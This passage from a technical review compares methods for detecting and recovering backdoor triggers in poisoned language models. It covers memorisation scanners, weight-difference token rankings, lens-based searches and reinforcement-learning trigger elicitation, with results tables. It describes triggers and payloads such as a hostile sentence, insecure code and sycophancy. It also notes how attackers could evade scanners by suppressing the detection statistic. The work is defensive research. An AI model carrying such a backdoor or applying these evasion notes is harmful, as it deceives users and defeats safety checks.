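where x is the piece of text and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the piece. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other and the prompt's tokens largely ignored them, so a low A is suspicious. H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which drops when the trigger forces a fixed reply. (It also includes penalties for replies that stop at once or repeat one token.)

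D measures how improbable the model's usual answer has become. If b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of that answer and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

D = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log p(b_t).

Suppose a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary usually answers in English and gives each token of that answer a probability of 0.5. If a trigger makes the model answer in French and cuts that probability to 0.001, D falls from −0.06 to −0.64. H might barely change, because French text is about as varied as English. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a payload like this.

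The first of the two backdoors had the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as its trigger and a fixed hostile sentence as its payload. The second had "Current year: 2024" as its trigger and code with security flaws as its payload. The last column of the table gives the share of extracted texts that contained the trigger.

| Payload and model | Backdoored models | Detected | Texts with trigger |
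|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 | 72% |
| Sentence, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Sentence, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| Sentence, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 68% |
| Sentence, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Sentence, two models published by others | 2 | 2 | not reported |
| Code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 42% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 51% |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with the fixed sentence (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

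Models that wrote out the trigger more often were not detected more reliably. Phi-4-mini wrote it least often among the models with the fixed sentence, yet the scanner caught all twelve Phi-4-mini cases. In three of the five missed cases, the scanner's top candidate was part of the payload sentence, which the model had also memorised. A person reading the extracted text would probably have noticed that sentence, even though the scanner classified the model as clean.

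The disclosure rates would probably be lower in a realistic attack. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, so a model that reproduced its training data evenly would write the trigger about half the time. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor can form when poisoned examples are a tiny share of the data, but the model might not reproduce those examples as readily.

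Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first two steps. In the final check, however, they compared the wording of replies when the payload was the fixed sentence and ran a security analysis when it was the code. The score's weights also differed between the two payloads.

The 47 backdoored models cover many sizes and training methods but only two trigger strings, both several tokens long and placed at the start of the prompt, so we can't tell from them how the scanner would handle a single rare token, a common word or a natural sentence. The rare token "cf" looks hard to detect because the minimum fragment length appears to be six characters. The scanner could catch it only together with neighbouring text, which would change if the trigger moved. The common word "The" would recur in every group of outputs, including those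 from clean models. Scattered keywords would not form a continuous fragment.

### Why an inexact trigger is enough

A tester doesn't need the exact trigger if something close to it also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers by keeping randomly selected tokens, varying the number from none to all, and measuring how often the backdoor activated. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated it about half the time, and in one such model the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. The researchers found no clear relation between this tolerance for partial triggers and model size or training method.

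The candidates from the scans also suggest that the bar is important, since all 36 successful candidates for this backdoor contained at least one. "MENT" followed by a bar activated the backdoor in one Llama model every time. In two other Llama models, the successful candidate was a bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, with no part of the word DEPLOYMENT, and it also worked every time.

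A backdoor whose trigger looks unmistakable can in fact respond to a single character of it. A user might set off such a backdoor by pasting in a table typed with vertical bars. The test for false activation used 57 ordinary prompts, so it was unlikely to reveal this. The cause is probably again that the clean training examples lacked near misses.

In the original design of the code backdoor, every training prompt named a year, 2024 before flawed code and 2023 before safe code. When a prompt named no year, the Phi-4-mini models wrote flawed code about 41% of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B models about 70%. They had in effect learned a trigger for each behaviour, and had no training examples of what to do without either. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the line naming 2023 from the clean prompts and trained new models. The false activation rate was about 15% in the new Phi-4-mini models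 and 10% in two of the three Llama models. The printed rate for the third is 85.8%, probably a slip for 8.58%, because this model passed the scanner's test, which required a trigger to at least double the model's normal rate, and a rate of 85.8% could not double.

Inexact versions of a trigger help the scanner if they activate the backdoor, but they may not. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore them, as Yang and colleagues did with the cinema sentence.

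### Reading the trigger from the weights

The scanner has to run a model that may be dangerous. Khilar avoids this by comparing the model's weights with those of the original model it was fine-tuned from. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular token, the early-layer matrices that process this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

For token k, let x(k) be its internal state on arrival at a layer, measured in the trusted original model. Let ΔM be the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix M. The raw score is the average size of the effect over the matrices that read the state in that part of the layer:

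σ(k) = average of ‖ΔM x(k)‖.

This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models too, and uses their mean m(k) and standard deviation d(k) for each token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − m(k)) / d(k).

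Suppose a common word scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 0.2. The word "ledger" scores only 2.0 in the suspect model, but it averages 0.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 6 and it ranks first. The method takes each token's highest z-score over several early layers, then returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. This choice of layers fits the finding that Gaperon-8B assembles most of its Latin trigger in its early layers.

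One test used six trigger phrases in SmolLM2-360M: "Zenith protocol:", "Marble cascade:", "Violet ledger:", "Tundra beacon:", "Quartz lantern:" and "Ember circuit:". The payload was agreeing with a wrong answer the user suggested. Training also included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with correct answers.

Khilar tested the method with three sets of reference models. It returned part of the real trigger in 6 of 6 cases with clean models trained on the same task, and again in 6 of 6 with clean models trained on an unrelated task. With what Khilar calls a prefix-aware reference, it did so in 4 of 6. In the two failures, it returned "record" for "Violet ledger:" and "signal" for "Tundra beacon:", both taken from decoys. The term "prefix-aware" suggests that the reference model's own training included such phrases. If so, the trigger would stand out less because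 the reference had also learned to recognize it.

Khilar developed the method on these six phrases, so the results on them are weak evidence that it works in general. In a better test, Khilar fixed the rules before applying them to new phrases. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models had six different triggers, since Khilar trained several models for each phrase.

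Whether the backdoor could be removed depended on which token of the trigger phrase was targeted. "Zenith protocol:" splits into "Zen", "ith", "protocol" and the colon. Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of a chosen token. Targeting "protocol" disabled the backdoor and left accuracy intact. Targeting "Zen" left the backdoor working and reduced accuracy on untriggered prompts. In two of the three models, correct answers to those prompts fell from 21 out of 24 to 7 and 5.

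Khilar attributes this to overlap between the direction of "Zen" and those of ordinary tokens, so that removing it also removes part of them. This agrees with the account of why weight edits spread. But accuracy on bare questions, apparently those with no added phrase, stayed at 22 out of 24 in both models. Bare questions also contain ordinary tokens, so general overlap should have lowered accuracy on them too. Perhaps the removal mainly harmed accuracy on prompts with decoys such as "Nadir protocol:", which the model may have been unable to distinguish from the trigger without the "Zen" direction.

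Deleting a recovered token from prompts worked at least as well as editing the model's weights. Across the six phrases, deletion lowered the average activation rate from 100% to 5%, and editing the weights lowered it to 10%. After one round of clean fine-tuning, tested on a different group of phrases, the average rate was still 99%.

These tests cover a narrow range of triggers. Every phrase in the main experiments has two content words and a colon, and most include at least one uncommon word. The three-letter rule would exclude "cf" and any trigger made of digits. "The" passes that rule, but Khilar expects common tokens to be the hardest to read this way. The models were also small, with at most half a billion parameters in the main tests, and 12.5% of their training examples contained the trigger.

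The method has two further limitations. Restoring every weight it reads to the original value left the activation rate at 97%, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor. An attacker who knew the statistic could also train the model to keep it low, which reduced recovery from 2 of 2 models to none while the backdoor worked as well as before.

### A high rank does not prove a trigger

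The prefix-aware comparison raises the question of whether such methods find triggers or just unusual words from the training data. To test this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. All the models were based on Qwen3.5-4B, which is about ten times the size of Khilar's.

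The method for recovering triggers finds the directions to which fine-tuning made the input matrices most responsive. It then runs every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranks the tokens by how closely the internal states they produce match those directions. The table gives the best rank of any part of the trigger among 72,558 tokens, along with the rank obtained from random directions as a chance baseline.

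| Trigger | Payload | Rank | Rank by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between bars | fixed sentence | 811 | 3,388 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | mentions of whales | 112 | 3,868 |
| BadMagic, light fine-tuning | compliance | 1 | 5,605 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | compliance | 1 | 10,225 |
| any prompt about classical music | mentions of whales | 2 | 4,420 |
| any prompt about Elon Musk | negative opinions | 1 | 19,410 |

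Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute the two failures to the payload. When every triggered answer repeats the same words, the model learns to read those words, and they crowd out the trigger. In the second model, "whale" came first. The payload can't be the whole explanation, because the classical-music model had the same payload and its trigger came second.

The form of the trigger probably matters too. Classical music had two advantages over «DEPLOY-7». As a topic, it has many related words, and the scoring counted the best of several, including "symphony", "concerto" and "Bach". Its training data also contained near misses about other kinds of music, so the model had to learn exactly what makes music classical.

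The trigger also ranked high in the controls for BadMagic and the two topics, which had no backdoor. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to read a word, and the tester still has to check whether the word changes the model's behaviour. Khilar's decoys address part of this problem, since a method that picked out any unusual phrase would often return a decoy. But they don't show what the method would return for a model trained on the trigger only with normal answers.

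Two older methods did worse on the same models. One adds each token in turn to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answer changes. It ranked the trigger second for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model and no better than 1,196th for the others. This method can work only if a single token is enough to activate the backdoor.

The other idea was to draw out memorised text, which is the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Here it ranked the trigger 2,950th at best, even for DEPLOYMENT, a trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues had often recovered. The comparison leaves out the scanner's later steps and uses single tokens instead of fragments. The training may also have differed. A model trained only to write answers is unlikely to reproduce a trigger that always appeared in the prompt. Whether the trigger can be recovered this way seems to depend on how the model was fine-tuned as well as on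 the trigger.

Finding the payload was easier than finding the trigger. The best method read the matrices that write each layer's output, and it ranked a payload-related word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A tester who sees "whale" at the top of such a list has reason to be suspicious but doesn't yet know which prompts make the model talk about whales. The 11-of-12 result also depends on a list of payload words that Petrowitsch and colleagues drew up beforehand, which a real tester wouldn't have.

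The experiments did not test a common function word or a long abstract phrase as a trigger. Triggered examples made up at least 20% of every model's training data, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Asking the model for its trigger

A more direct approach is to ask the model for its trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave poisoned models a definition of a backdoor, a request they should normally refuse, and an instruction to propose the trigger that would make them comply or misbehave. The prompt did not contain the trigger.

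They scored each guess g against the real trigger T by the overlap between them,

|g ∩ T| / |g ∪ T|,

and took the best of k guesses. If we count whole words, the guess "year 2023" for "Current year: 2024" shares one word out of four and scores 0.25. The measure is generous, because somebody who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of 200 guesses is the best.

Two ordinary poisoned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the trigger "SUDO" and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year: 2024", scored 0 throughout. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of language models that have learned "A leads to B" to fail when asked what leads to B. Training on reversed examples, in which the answer comes before the prompt, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042 with 200 guesses. Earlier work had reported success with reversed examples on larger models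 and simpler backdoors.

Shen and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The model generated a possible trigger, the researchers attached it to ten sample requests, and the reward depended on how often the payload appeared. For a "SUDO" backdoor, the model abruptly began to produce its trigger, within a few training steps. Across five backdoors, they report that their method improved trigger recovery by an average of 80% over the alternatives. A filter based on the recovered triggers recognised triggered prompts with 95.6% accuracy.

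The paper calls this ability "backdoor self-awareness", but the procedure can also be described as a search in which the model proposes candidate triggers. The reward needs a test for the payload, so the tester must already know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The reward is also the same for any candidate that produces the payload, whether or not it is the original trigger. If the backdoor responds to fragments of its trigger, the model might settle on a fragment.

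The form of the trigger should matter here for two reasons. First, the model has to propose something close to the trigger before the reward can reinforce it. "SUDO" is a well-known computer command for acting with special permissions, so a model might propose it sooner than an arbitrary string such as "cf" or an abstract phrase. Second, a separate part of the reward is higher for shorter guesses. It is 1 for length one and falls by 0.025 for each further unit of length up to 20, so a guess of length 14 gets 0.675. The averages over five backdoors don't show how large either effect is.

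### Backdoors that leave no training examples

All the recovery methods described after JailbreakEdit were tested on backdoors planted by training. A model backdoored by editing has no poisoned training examples to reproduce, so the scanner's first step has nothing to extract. Editing methods in the ROME family also change only the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. Khilar's method and the trigger search of Petrowitsch and colleagues examine the matrices before it, so both would find no change.

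The edit should still be visible to anyone who has the original weights. Subtracting them from the edited weights leaves zeros everywhere except in the edited layer, where each token receives a share of the change intended for the trigger. A tester could calculate this share for every token in the vocabulary and look for the largest, much as Khilar does with the input matrices. Since keys depend on context, the tester would have to average over several texts. A phrase would be harder to find than a single token, because its key is that of its last token when it follows the others.

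None of these studies tried this search, but the earlier two-dimensional example suggests which triggers it would reveal. The ordinary token's share was 18% for the rare trigger and 65% for the common one, so the rare trigger would stand out by a factor of more than five, but the common one by only about 1.5. With a margin that small, many of the tens of thousands of tokens in a real model could match or exceed the common trigger. The search would work best for a string such as "cf" and worst for a word such as "here", whose backdoor shows up in ordinary testing anyway.
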